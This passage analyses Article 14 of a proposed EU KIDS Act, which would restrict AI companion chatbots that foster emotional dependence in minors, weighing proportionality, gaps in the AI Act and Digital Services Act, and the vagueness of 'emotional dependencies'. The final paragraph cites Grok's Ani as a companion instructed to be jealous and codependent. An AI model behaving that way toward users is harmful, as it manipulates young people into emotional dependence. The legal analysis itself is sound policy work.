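European courts generally ask whether a limit on expression is proportionate to its purpose, so Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act would face a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. The main difficulties are whether it fits with other laws and whether it is precise enough.

The AI Act bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm and requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The Digital Services Act's duty to protect minors applies to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. Because conversations with a companion are private, a standalone companion app may not be covered, even though a social network with a built-in chatbot has to comply. Article 14 would close this gap. It would also cover designs that the AI Act permits, because its test is whether emotional dependence is likely, not whether significant harm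 is.

Euronews' *The EU Kids Act* (2026), an opinion piece by the lawyer Peter Caddock, warns that this breadth could create new obligations for companies whose services aren't aimed at children. That is hard to avoid with chatbots, since many teenagers confide in ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design for them.

The term "emotional dependencies" may be too vague to enforce consistently. EU law often uses broad terms that guidelines and courts then clarify, but companies must be able to work out what the law requires. Existing measures of attachment and dependence can give different results for the same chatbot. It might fail a test based on users' sadness when a conversation ends but pass one based on their failed attempts to cut down.

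The Commission could reduce this problem with guidelines that set a threshold for a specific measure, such as the share of young users who repeatedly try and fail to use the chatbot less. Without such guidelines, regulators could probably act only in the clearest cases, such as a companion that is open to minors and, like Grok's Ani, is instructed to be jealous and codependent.
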